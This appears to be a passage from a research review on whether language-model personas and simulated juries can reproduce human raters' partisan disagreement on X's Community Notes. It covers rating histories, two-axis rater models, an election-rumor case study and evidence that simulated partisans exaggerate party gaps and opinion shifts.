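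Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, tested whether labels from personas reflect individual differences as much as labels from people do. In one of their datasets, three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers of Western background had labeled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Sarumi and colleagues had Llama 2 13B label the same tweets in the role of six matching personas, then trained models to predict each set of labels, with and without information about who had written each label.

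The table shows the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both false alarms and misses.

| Labels of the Brexit tweets | Text only | Text and labeler's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 68.6 | 77.6 |
| Written by individual personas | 72.2 | 69.4 |

Knowing which person wrote a label improved the prediction by nine points, while knowing which persona wrote it made the prediction slightly worse. The personas also agreed with each other more than the people did. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.35 for the people and between 0.58 and 0.81 for the personas, depending on the temperature. The test had only six labelers and used Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so a current model might do better.

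### Past ratings in the prompt

A designer can also put a person's past ratings in the prompt and ask the model to predict the next one. Sorensen and Choi used this method to win a competition on predicting disagreement (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). Their prompt lists the rater's demographics, then as many of the rater's earlier judgments as fit into 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then the new item. They first trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on more than 40 other datasets to make it better at learning from such examples, then on the competition data.

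They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Lower numbers in the table are better. The irony and logic rows show error rates, and the sarcasm and paraphrase rows show the average distance from the person's real answer.

| Task | Average number of past ratings | Full system | Only one past rating | No demographics | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 16 | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.295 | 0.316 |
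| Sarcasm | 29 | 0.156 | 0.185 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 35 | 0.119 | 0.216 | 0.122 | 0.362 |
| Logical relation | 29 | 0.270 | 0.321 | 0.268 | 0.345 |

Cutting the history to one rating made predictions worse on every task, while dropping the demographics made almost no difference. The paraphrase and logic tests covered only four raters and about 200 ratings each, so the first two rows are stronger evidence. On irony, the full system's error rate was only 2.7 percentage points lower than that of always giving the most common answer.

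Pasting old ratings into the prompt of an untrained model may not work. Without the two rounds of training, the same 12B model got 33.6% of the irony judgments wrong, which is worse than always giving the most common answer.

The examples also need to come from the right person. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models five examples unconnected to any particular rater and asked how people would divide over a text. The examples improved predictions in 80% of comparisons on hate speech but worsened them in every comparison on the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They also found that models trained to reason on problems with one right answer did worse than ordinary chat models on the texts that divided people most, so a stronger reasoning model may not make a better simulated rater.

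### Political answers

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) compared putting a person's or party's known answers to political questions in the prompt with training a separate model on them. The data came from 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 respondents to the American National Election Studies, three from each point on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The training first taught the model to argue for a position, then rewarded it for reasoning its way to the answer the person or party had given.

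These scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers, so a model that always gives the commonest answer does badly.

| | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always the commonest answer | 37.4 | 27.4 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers in the prompt | 56.0 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the answers | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
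| Magistral 24B, answers in the prompt | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Magistral 24B, trained on the answers | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Models trained on rating histories did better than prompted personas in every comparison. On the American questions, the prompted models did no better than random guessing, and Llama scored almost the same as always giving the most common answer would. But the trained model's score of 45.4 is still poor for an imitation of one voter, and reaching it required a separate model with 67 known answers. The American test was also small, with 12 questions per respondent.

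This seems to conflict with the competition result, where examples in the prompt worked well, but Sorensen and Choi had trained their model to use such examples, while Berdoz and colleagues tested ordinary models. In both studies, a rating history helped much more when the model had been trained to use it.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses political records to simulate lawmakers' ratings of a proposed bridging statement. Each simulated lawmaker compares the statement with its own earlier positions and writes a one-sentence verdict. A program converts the verdict into a score between 1 and 5, because models tend to produce scores near the middle of the scale when they give a number directly.

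None of these studies shows how close a persona prompt that names the rater's party comes to a rating history on political notes, which is the question that matters most for a platform. The nearest evidence comes from digital twins, models that answer survey questions as one particular person, and it is mixed. For the interview-based simulations mentioned earlier, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives a score of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added, compared with 0.74 for demographics alone. By contrast, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an accuracy of 0.748 with each person's full record and 0.746 with demographics alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. Random answers scored 0.629.

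The difference probably arises from how closely the new questions resemble the old ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested predictions outside the range of the original data, where a person's record may be of little use. Someone's ratings of 50 notes about immigration should help a lot in predicting their rating of the 51st, but less in predicting their rating of a chatbot's answer on abortion.

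### Personas do better on group averages

A bridging score usually needs each camp's average, and individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divide the expected squared error of a predicted average into two parts:

expected error = error in the systematic part + σ²/n

The systematic error is the part that the text and the raters' demographics can explain. σ² is the variance of individual quirks, which demographics cannot explain, and n is the number of people in the average. Suppose that σ² is 0.20 and that adding demographics cuts the systematic error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the total error falls 4%, from 0.23 to 0.22. For the average of 50 people, it falls 29%, from 0.034 to 0.024.

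Their tests with nine prompted models followed this pattern. Adding demographics raised accuracy on individual judgments of whether a text was offensive only from 0.587 to 0.589. It cut the squared error from 0.263 to 0.230 for the averages of demographic groups and from 0.191 to 0.132 for the average of all raters. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who rated the same text.

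*Beyond Demographics* mainly scored predictions for individuals, so the failure of demographics there doesn't rule out using personas to estimate what a camp thinks. But asking the model about the group directly may work better, as it did in the studies described earlier. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also found that asking directly worked better, on 84 questions from a large American political survey. Rating histories have a clearer advantage when the scoring rule needs to place individual raters, as the full Community Notes algorithm does.

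### What a history costs

The most basic difficulty with training on rating histories is collecting them. X publishes its ratings under anonymous identifiers, but most developers have nothing similar. In the study of chatbot answers by Stray and colleagues, each participant read only four answers, too few to build a profile on. Miller and colleagues note that X prohibits using its programming interfaces or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, which could prevent developers from training the larger language models on X's rating histories.

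Long prompts are also slow. Sorensen and Choi needed 23.5 hours on one graphics processor to predict 18,693 irony ratings, or about 4.5 seconds each, though they had not optimized the process. At that speed, a jury of 100 would take more than 12 hours to rate 100 candidates for a single post. Summaries would shorten the prompts, but *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports mixed evidence. Summarizing interviews barely reduced accuracy in one project, but in another, a summary of each person's survey answers did worse than the full record.

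New raters are a problem for every version. A model trained on ID numbers has no information about them, and the Community Notes formula starts them near zero. Putting examples in the prompt should adapt most easily, since it needs no retraining, but the competition didn't test this on new raters because everyone in its test set was also in its training data. A short questionnaire might be enough. De and colleagues placed each participant on the axis by having them rate ten political notes that had strongly divided earlier raters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which even a few ratings of highly controversial texts let a personalized model clearly outperform a general one.

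Histories also go out of date. A rater factor summarizes years of ratings, so it responds slowly if someone's views change, and a newly contested issue may have no counterpart in the training data. Splitting the data by date, as De and colleagues did, tests a model only on the period just after its training ends, not a year or two later.

Finally, the notes being rated change over time. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that human-written notes with more citations received higher ratings, but that citations made almost no difference for notes written by language models. A network trained only on human-written notes could learn to reward citations and then overrate AI-written notes with many citations. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing 52% of the notes that reached helpful status, so a jury trained on the ratings that De and colleagues used would now be rating many notes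 of a kind missing from its training data.

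## Do simulated raters recover who disagrees with whom on Community Notes?

There is little direct evidence that simulated raters recover who disagrees with whom. The network behind Supernotes predicted individual ratings well, but the published results don't show how much of that accuracy came from information about a juror's viewpoint. There is even less evidence for prompted personas, partly because benchmarks tend to measure how well a model predicts the verdict on a note. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), for example, uses 104,966 notes to test whether a model can tell if a note is helpful and why, but not which side found it helpful.

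A model can predict verdicts without any information about the camps. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) replayed X's decisions on 1,670 notes that ended up as either helpful or not helpful. A simple majority vote of the raters matched X's decision 99.1% of the time. These were easy cases, with an average of 121 ratings each, and the sample left out notes that remained undecided, as notes usually do when the two camps disagree about them.

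A note's topic also helps predict whether X will publish it. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed, X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4% of notes about elections and 6.7% of notes about immigration. A model that used only the topic would do better than chance, so a fair test should compare notes on the same topic.

### What a proper test would compare

X doesn't release note factors, but researchers can estimate them from the public ratings. Chuai and colleagues ran X's code to get an intercept and a factor for each note. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of the feature that lets users ask for a note, also used both numbers and treated a factor's distance from zero as a measure of how much the note divides raters.

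To test a simulated jury, a researcher could put its ratings through the same formula and compare four things with the results from real raters:

- *Note intercepts.* These show whether the jury likes each note about as much as real raters do, after setting viewpoint aside.
- *Note factors.* These show which camp prefers the note and by how much. The formula doesn't fix which end of the axis is positive, so the researcher has to line up the two sets first.
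- *The order of notes near the threshold.* A note needs an intercept of about 0.40, so a jury that only separates excellent notes from terrible ones is not much use. Suppose its scores are off by 0.09 on average, as they were for Supernotes on past notes. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated, the jury would rank a note at 0.43 above a note at 0.37 only about two times in three.
- *Held-out ratings by camp.* These are real ratings that the simulator has never seen, grouped by the rater's position. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* counts raters with a factor below −0.15 as left, those above 0.15 as right, and everyone else as neutral.

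The neutral group is a problem for this last comparison because it mixes centrists with people who have rated too little for the formula to place them. Andreou and Sirivianos found two distinct clusters of raters on the main axis only when they excluded people with fewer than 50 ratings. A test by camp should probably exclude these people too.

Researchers could also test simulators on new notes as the ratings arrive. According to Miller and colleagues, X shows the developers of successful AI writers live rating counts for three groups of raters, those with positive, neutral and negative rater factors. A simulator's predictions of how those groups would rate new notes could not have come from memorizing old ones.

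A simulator could match the total amount of disagreement on Community Notes and still sort contributors into two camps far too neatly. Bertani and colleagues compared contributors' behavior before and after the bridging algorithm replaced the 84% rule in 2022. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but a measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. There was more disagreement, and less of it followed a single dividing line. Other changes at the company may have contributed to these shifts.

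### How errors about each camp reach the score

Suppose a note's real approval is 0.8 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The simplified formula used earlier gives it an intercept of 0.7 and a factor of −0.1. The table shows what three faulty simulators would produce for the same note.

| | Left | Right | Note intercept | Note factor | Less favorable camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real raters | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
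| Simulator that doubles the gap | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Simulator wrong only about the right | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Simulator too harsh on both sides | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The simulator that doubles the gap makes the two camps look much more hostile than they are, but its errors cancel in the intercept, which is exactly right. They don't cancel under a rule that scores a note by its less favorable camp, where the score drops from 0.6 to 0.5. They also affect maximum equal approval, because the simulated gap is 0.4 instead of 0.2. The simulator that is wrong only about the right has no opposite error to offset this one, so the intercept drops to 0.6.

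If e_L and e_R are the errors in the predicted approval of the left and the right, then

error in the intercept = (e_L + e_R) / 2

error in the factor = (e_R − e_L) / 2

A test therefore needs to compare both intercepts and factors. The simulator that doubles the gap would get a perfect score if the test compared only intercepts, as would the one that is too harsh on everybody if it compared only factors. Harshness is the easiest of the three errors to fix because, if it is the same for every note, the ranking is still correct and the designer can lower the threshold by 0.1.

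When a simulator exaggerates the partisan gap in approval, its errors won't always cancel. Approval can't go above 1, so if the real figures are 0.95 and 0.75, doubling the gap gives 1 and 0.65 instead of 1.05 and 0.65, and the intercept falls from 0.85 to 0.825. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X's current system also requires a note's factor to be within 0.5 of zero, so an exaggerated factor could cause a note to be rejected in a simulation even when its intercept is right.

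### What the indirect evidence shows

Few, if any, published studies compare prompted personas with the real camps of raters on Community Notes. *Towards Multi-Agent-Simulation-Based Community Note Evaluation* (June 2026) may be one. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) list it in *No Note Is an Island* among the benchmarks that use X's notes. The other evidence is less direct.

Fan and colleagues studied Weibo, a Chinese social media platform with a feature similar to Community Notes, but where the company decides which notes to approve. They asked language models to score 2,000 notes from 1 to 5 on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, then compared the scores with those of six experienced users. All four general models tested without examples scored the notes too low. The worst was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, whose scores were too low by 1.70 points on evidence and 1.64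 on objectivity.

That looks like the harsh simulator in the table, whose constant error is easy to correct, but the models also ranked the notes poorly. Their scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.21 to 0.25, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Training reduced the average error but did not improve the ranking. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, had an average error of 0.75 points after training on scores that another model had assigned, compared with 1.10 for GPT-6 Astra, but its correlation with the human scores was still only 0.24.

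This is weak evidence about partisan raters, since Fan and colleagues asked the models to judge quality, not to answer as members of a political camp. *Handle with CARE* (2026) comes closer to persona prompting, using language models to simulate how 207 Reddit communities would react to 2,194 posts. Telling the model which community it represented did not consistently make the reactions more realistic. A Reddit community is not a political camp, but if naming a specific community with its own habits doesn't reliably help, we shouldn't assume that telling a model to answer as a "conservative" makes its ratings more realistic.

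In the version that Miller and colleagues describe, X's own AI writer doesn't simulate the camps. Before submitting a note, it checks the draft with an outcome predictor, a customized version of X's Grok model. It relies on real people's ratings to find out which side objects. Once people start rating, a second, much simpler model uses the live counts from the three groups of raters, and can delete a note that seems to be failing after as few as three ratings.

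### A second line of disagreement

So far we have assumed that raters fall into two camps, left and right, along a single dimension. If they also disagree along other dimensions, a simulator could reproduce both camps perfectly and still miss some of the disagreement.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic scoring formula to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people on 2.33 million notes, giving each rater and note a position on two axes instead of one. The first axis appears to separate left from right, which is consistent with outside research on 13 countries. Notes about immigration and elections divide raters strongly along it. On the second axis, COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine are the topics furthest from zero, while immigration is close to zero. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official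 statistics.

A more flexible formula will fit the ratings it was trained on at least as well as a simpler one, so they tested it on ratings they had held back from a later, smaller release of the data, with 55.7 million ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint axes, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely reduced it. When they shuffled the ratings, two axes predicted no better than none, as expected.

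The second axis might still have reflected the notes' subjects rather than the raters' views. To rule this out, they removed every note about COVID or Ukraine and estimated each rater's position on both axes from eight other topics. Keeping those positions fixed, they used half of the ratings on each removed topic to estimate where its notes lay, then predicted the other half. The table shows the typical prediction error.

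| Removed topic | No viewpoints | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.384 | 0.335 | 0.271 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.383 | 0.352 | 0.282 |

On both topics, the second axis helped more than the first, which is good evidence that raters have a second kind of viewpoint that carries over from one topic to another.

Labeling the second axis "trust in institutions" is a plausible guess based on where topics fall along it, but this test is not good evidence for the label. The second axis from the test correlated only weakly with the second axis from the full data (0.26 in absolute value), and equally weakly with the first. Andreou and Sirivianos had no survey of what the raters trust, and they say that part of the axis may reflect region or language.

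### Should notes that split the second axis be published?

Andreou and Sirivianos then examined notes that barely divide the left from the right. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, they kept the fifth with the least disagreement on the first axis and sorted those into five groups by their distance from zero on the second. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group closest to zero and 11.7% of those in the group furthest away. The minimum number of ratings matters because notes far from zero on the second axis attract fewer ratings, which would lower their chances of publication anyway.

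Notes far out on the second axis had lower intercepts even when X's formula had two axes, so a two-axis version wouldn't publish them under the current rule either. Some of them may just be less helpful, rather than good notes missed because the formula has only one axis. But the one-axis version loses the information that people at one end of the second axis like these notes, so they appear to have weak appeal and little disagreement.

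Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish such notes, because the answer depends on what bridging is meant to achieve. Requiring agreement on both axes would make the rule stricter than it is now, and a correction about vaccines would need approval from people who distrust health agencies. The rule would be looser if agreement on either axis were enough, since it would then let through notes that Democrats and Republicans both accept but that people who distrust institutions in both parties reject. The ratings can show that this divide exists, but they can't determine which side a note should have to satisfy.

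### What a party label leaves out

A simulator that gets only a party label can't recover this second divide. Suppose that half of each party trusts health agencies, and that approval of a vaccine note is 0.9 among those who do and 0.3 among those who don't. Approval is then 0.6 in both parties. A simulator could predict both averages perfectly and correctly show no disagreement between the parties, but miss the 0.6 gap within each party between people who trust the agencies and people who don't.

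The simulator could also make the opposite error. A model may treat distrust of health agencies as a conservative trait, and so predict 0.9 for the left and 0.3 for the right. The midpoint is still 0.6, but the model has misrepresented a divide within both parties as one between them. Party and trust probably overlap among real raters, so the truth for most notes will lie between these two cases.

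The midpoint is always 0.6 in this example, so a designer who checks only intercepts would never notice the difference. It changes the score when the scoring rule uses the less favorable group's approval, which is 0.6 if the groups are parties but 0.3 if they are people who do and don't trust health agencies.

One remedy would be to add trust to the persona, for example by including "You don't trust public health agencies" in the prompt. The designer would then need a survey to find how common each combination of party and trust is, as in silicon sampling. Rating histories could also help, since someone's votes on past vaccine notes are some evidence of their trust in health agencies, but only if the simulator is given the votes themselves. The Supernotes network is given only a juror's position on the one axis, so it can miss the same differences in trust that a party label misses.

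### Sixty notes on an election rumor

A rumor about the June 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles shows how hard these predictions can be. Posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that Spencer Pratt, the best-known conservative candidate, had received none of them. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to a screenshot taken after the Associated Press's automated feed updated some candidates' totals and before it updated Pratt's about a minute later. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The county's records were public, and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles called the claim false.

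In data downloaded on 10 June, DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that spread the rumor. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly said the rumor was false, and eight defended it. None of the 60 had reached helpful status. NoteTracker, a university dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked, classified nearly all of them as deadlocked.

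A faithful simulator should therefore predict that accurate, well-sourced corrections will fail, which may be difficult for a language model. If the model can identify the rumor as false, either from its training data or from the sources cited in the note, its simulated conservative may approve the note for the same reasons a fact-checker would. An outcome predictor that has learned to associate good sources with success could make the same mistake.

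A crude simulator could also get this case right by accident. If it made every conservative reject every note that contradicts a conservative claim, it would correctly predict that all 51 corrections would fail, but it would be wrong about every correction that conservatives do accept. Since X published none of the 60 notes, a program that always answered "not published" would also be right about all of them. To tell these simulators apart, a researcher would have to compare their predictions with the ratings from each side.

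DiResta doesn't report those ratings, but it's reasonable to infer that conservative raters blocked the notes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that most notes about elections divide raters almost entirely along the left-right axis. But belief in this rumor also depended on whether people trusted county officials and the Associated Press, so the second axis may have played a part.

Another possible explanation is that the raters were not a balanced group. DiResta points out that the people who rate a note tend to be those who saw the post, although posts with this many views should have reached plenty of people on both sides. If too few people from one camp rated the note, the formula could not have found agreement even if that camp would have approved. A simulated jury with equal numbers from each side would predict what a balanced group thinks of the note, but to predict whether X will show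 it, the designer also has to predict who will rate it.

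## Do simulated partisans disagree the way real ones do?

Language models prompted to answer as partisans usually disagree too much with the other party and too little with their own. They also follow the party line across issues more closely than real partisans do, and often react differently from them to new information. Most of the evidence comes from survey questions about opinions. Fewer studies test ratings of texts, which a bridging score needs.

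### Why matching the averages isn't enough

Disagreement between partisans has at least four properties that a simulator could get right or wrong:

- *The party gap* is the difference between the two parties' average answers.
- *Variety within a party* is how much supporters of the same party differ on one question.
- *Consistency across issues* is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts that person's opinion on another.
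- *Change after new information* is how far people move, and in which direction, after they read or hear something.

A simulator that matches each party's average gets the party gap right, but it can still get the other three wrong. Suppose four Republicans answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Answers on climate | Answers on taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 7, 3, 7, 3 |
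| Uniform personas | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Party-line personas | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 3, 3 |

Every row averages 5 on both issues, so a researcher who checks only averages would accept either set of personas. The uniform personas all hold the same opinion. The party-line personas vary as much as the real voters on each issue, but their views on climate perfectly predict their views on taxes. These numbers also don't measure how anyone would respond to a new argument.

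Variety and consistency don't affect the midpoint for a single note, but they do affect the full Community Notes algorithm.

### Too far apart and too alike

In November 2026, Bang and colleagues compared simple demographic personas with real respondents to three American surveys. The table covers the one survey that all three models answered, in which 622 people gave their views on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 means the personas matched the real respondents.

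| Compared with people | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party gap | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

Across all three surveys, simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers. Sampling error can't account for these differences, because two separate samples of real people differed by at most 20% on any of these measures.

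The last row of the table is so extreme because a wide gap and a narrow spread compound each other. With two parties of equal size,

share that party explains = (gap/2)² / ((gap/2)² + spread²)

If the real gap between the parties is 0.7 and the real spread within each party is 1, party explains about 11% of the variation in answers. GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated partisans had 2.2 times the real gap and 0.4 times the real spread, which would raise the share explained by party to about 79%.

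Bang and colleagues relate this to a finding in political science that goes back to Philip Converse in 1964. Most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and only a politically engaged minority hold views that fit together into an ideology. The personas answered as if everyone belonged to that minority.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model and the only closed one, was the most extreme on every measure. But it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, while the open models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its later ones more consistent with them, so the comparison doesn't prove that stronger models are worse. Still, it gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

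Role-play isn't the only cause of exaggeration. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the two parties on ten political questions, then compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves. They measured the exaggeration with a number γ:

guessed position = party's real average + γ × (party's real average − other party's real average)

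People who guessed the parties' positions had an average γ of 0.44, while the models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. Suppose Republicans actually average 5 and Democrats 3 on a seven-point scale. With a γ of 0.44, the guess for Republicans is about 5.9, and with GPT-4's γ of 0.89, it is about 6.8.

Part of this exaggeration may not be an error, since a party's official position can be more extreme than its supporters' views. But the human guessers answered the same question, so that doesn't explain why the models exaggerated more than the humans did. Of the six models, all now old, five again exaggerated the differences on a questionnaire about moral values on average, though one did so only slightly. Llama 3 8B tended to understate them. Prompts that warned the models about stereotyping or asked for reasons reduced a related measure of stereotyping in most cases, but no single prompt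 worked best everywhere.

An exaggerated simulation can still be more accurate than a partisan's own guess about the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), chatbots representing each party expressed more extreme environmental views than real partisans did. Yet Democrats misjudged Republicans' views on green products so badly that the Republican bot was still much more accurate. Such a simulation may be good enough for a quick idea of how the other side will react to a draft, but a score that decides what gets published has to meet a higher standard.

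### Why more randomness doesn't fix it

Raising the temperature seems an obvious way to make personas less uniform. It does weaken the excessive correlations between issues, but it does so by making each persona's answers more random. If the answers to two questions are equally noisy,

observed correlation = underlying correlation × reliability

where reliability is the correlation between a person's answers when someone asks the same question twice. Suppose that people's opinions on two issues have a correlation of 0.20, while perfectly reliable personas have one of 0.40. Adding noise until the personas' reliability falls to 0.50 brings their correlation down to 0.20, which looks exactly right. But real people are more stable than that. When the respondents in the survey above answered again ten days later, their reliability was about 0.65 to 0.75, depending on how strongly they identified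 with a party.

On Qwen, personas were only 33% to 59% as reliable as people even with the usual remedies, such as higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid party stereotypes. When asked the same question twice, these personas switched sides 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for people, so a researcher who used them to track opinion would find changes that never happened.

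The trade-off depends on the model. Gemma usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so raising the temperature barely changed its reliability or its excess correlations. GPT-6.1 Sol's personas were at least as stable as people, and their main problem was too much consistency.

Telling a model that real people hold mixed views did not help much. It cut the correlations between unrelated issues by at most about 15%, and it made simulated supporters of the same party even more alike.

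Rescaling the personas' answers to match published survey results does not repair the personas. If those results are available for each party, rescaling removes the excess party gap by construction, but it changes how many personas give each answer, not which opinions go together in the same persona. After Bang and colleagues rescaled the answers within each party, unrelated opinions were still 1.2 times as correlated in Qwen's personas as in people, and 2.0 times as correlated in Gemma's.

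### Giving each persona its own disagreements

Bang and colleagues instead propose *latent-predisposition personas*, which differ from their party in lasting ways. The method has four steps:

1. A program randomly assigns each persona a level of political engagement and priorities among six values, such as tradition and security. It also decides whether the persona is more liberal or more conservative than most people with similar politics on each issue. The most engaged quarter of personas get no such deviations, while the least engaged 40% get many.
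2. The model answers each question as the persona, and the program reads the probability of each possible answer.
3. The program sharpens those probabilities so that the persona mostly repeats itself. At the setting the researchers chose, a 60/40 split between two answers becomes about 94/6.
4. The program rescales the answers to match published averages, preferably for each party.

One of these personas is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. His description makes him noticeably more liberal on bank regulation and noticeably more conservative on taxes than similar people. The method doesn't use any real person's answers to assign these traits.

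Sharpening works here because the personas already differ from one another. When Bang and colleagues sharpened ordinary personas, the simulated members of each party converged on that party's most typical set of answers.

With the new personas on Qwen, the correlation between unrelated issues fell to 1.1 times the human level, and reliability was 95% of the human level. The researchers then compared kinds of personas at equal reliability, so that none could gain from random answers. The new personas reproduced the human correlations best for both open models on all three surveys. Personas with invented hobbies and routines in place of the political traits did much worse, so longer prompts alone don't explain the improvement.

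Even with this remedy, the correlations differ from those of a human sample by more than two human samples differ from each other. The deviations also help only on the issues that the description names. When Bang and colleagues left veterans' care and taxes out of the descriptions, opinions on those two issues stayed as closely correlated with opinions on the other issues as in ordinary personas. Someone simulating Community Notes raters would therefore need to know in advance which issues the notes will raise.

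With GPT-6.1 Sol, the new personas did best when the researchers had only the public's overall answers for rescaling, but not when they had separate results for each party. The model applied each stated deviation to every question on the same issue, which made its answers within an issue too consistent.

Step 4 is an even bigger problem for bridging because it requires real averages for every question, and for a new note those averages are what the simulation is supposed to predict. Some of the improvement in correlations remains without rescaling, at least on Qwen, but only rescaling by party guarantees the right party gap.

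### What happens after they read something new?

Simulated partisans can start with the right opinions and still change them too much. Bang and colleagues tested this with an experiment in which people read a news-style passage about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before giving their views on federal spending. People's views on the topic they had read about shifted by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The views of ordinary personas shifted by 0.64 on Qwen and 0.45 on Gemma. Those of latent-predisposition personas shifted by 0.39 and 0.31, still three to four times as much as people's. Qwen predicted fairly well which passages affected which opinions, but it overestimated the size of the effects.

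In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether personas respond to a balanced briefing as people do. They used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters discussed policy and answered the same questions before and after. Each persona had 13 attributes of a real participant, including party, age and income, and answered the questions before and after reading the briefing materials.

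Five questions measured hostility toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 10, with statements such as "They are not thinking clearly." Negative numbers in the table mean that hostility fell.

| | Participants or personas | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 526 | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | +0.41 to +0.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | −1.43 to −1.29 |
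| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | −1.19 to −0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | −1.56 to −1.29 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | −0.01 to +0.05 |

GPT-5.1's Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile. Gemini's, Claude's and Llama's personas moved in the same direction as people, but five to seven times as far. DeepSeek's hardly moved, and their difference from people was not statistically significant.

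The size of the overshoot is doubtful because one of the five statements, that "they" have good reasons for their views, is positive. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which is a fall in hostility, but the average counts it as a rise. Reversing that item makes the average change −0.62 for people, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 still changes in the opposite direction from people, but Gemini's change is about twice as large as people's instead of 6.5 times. Wali and Tayyab give item-by-item changes only for these two models, so the same correction isn't possible for Claude and Llama.

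The questions also referred to "those people" without naming a party. When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party, GPT-5.1's change shrank to +0.24 and Gemini's to −0.34. The clearer wording therefore removed most of Gemini's overshoot but not the reversal.

In another experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. That seems right, but if an article about pasta can move personas this far, some of the measured change doesn't come from weighing political arguments. They also didn't measure how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

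Even a perfect simulator might not have matched the participants exactly, because they also talked in small groups and heard from competing experts, while the personas only read. Simulating a group discussion brought GPT-5.1's change down to +0.17 but made Gemini's overshoot much larger.

Wali and Tayyab suggest that each model falls back on its own stereotype of a partisan, with GPT-5.1's partisans hostile to the other side and Gemini's favoring their own. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on four of the five hostility questions but only 12 of 47 policy questions, a difference that isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gemini's personas became more willing to agree with mostly negative statements about their own party, which is hard to describe as favoritism. The tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026, so newer models may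 behave differently.

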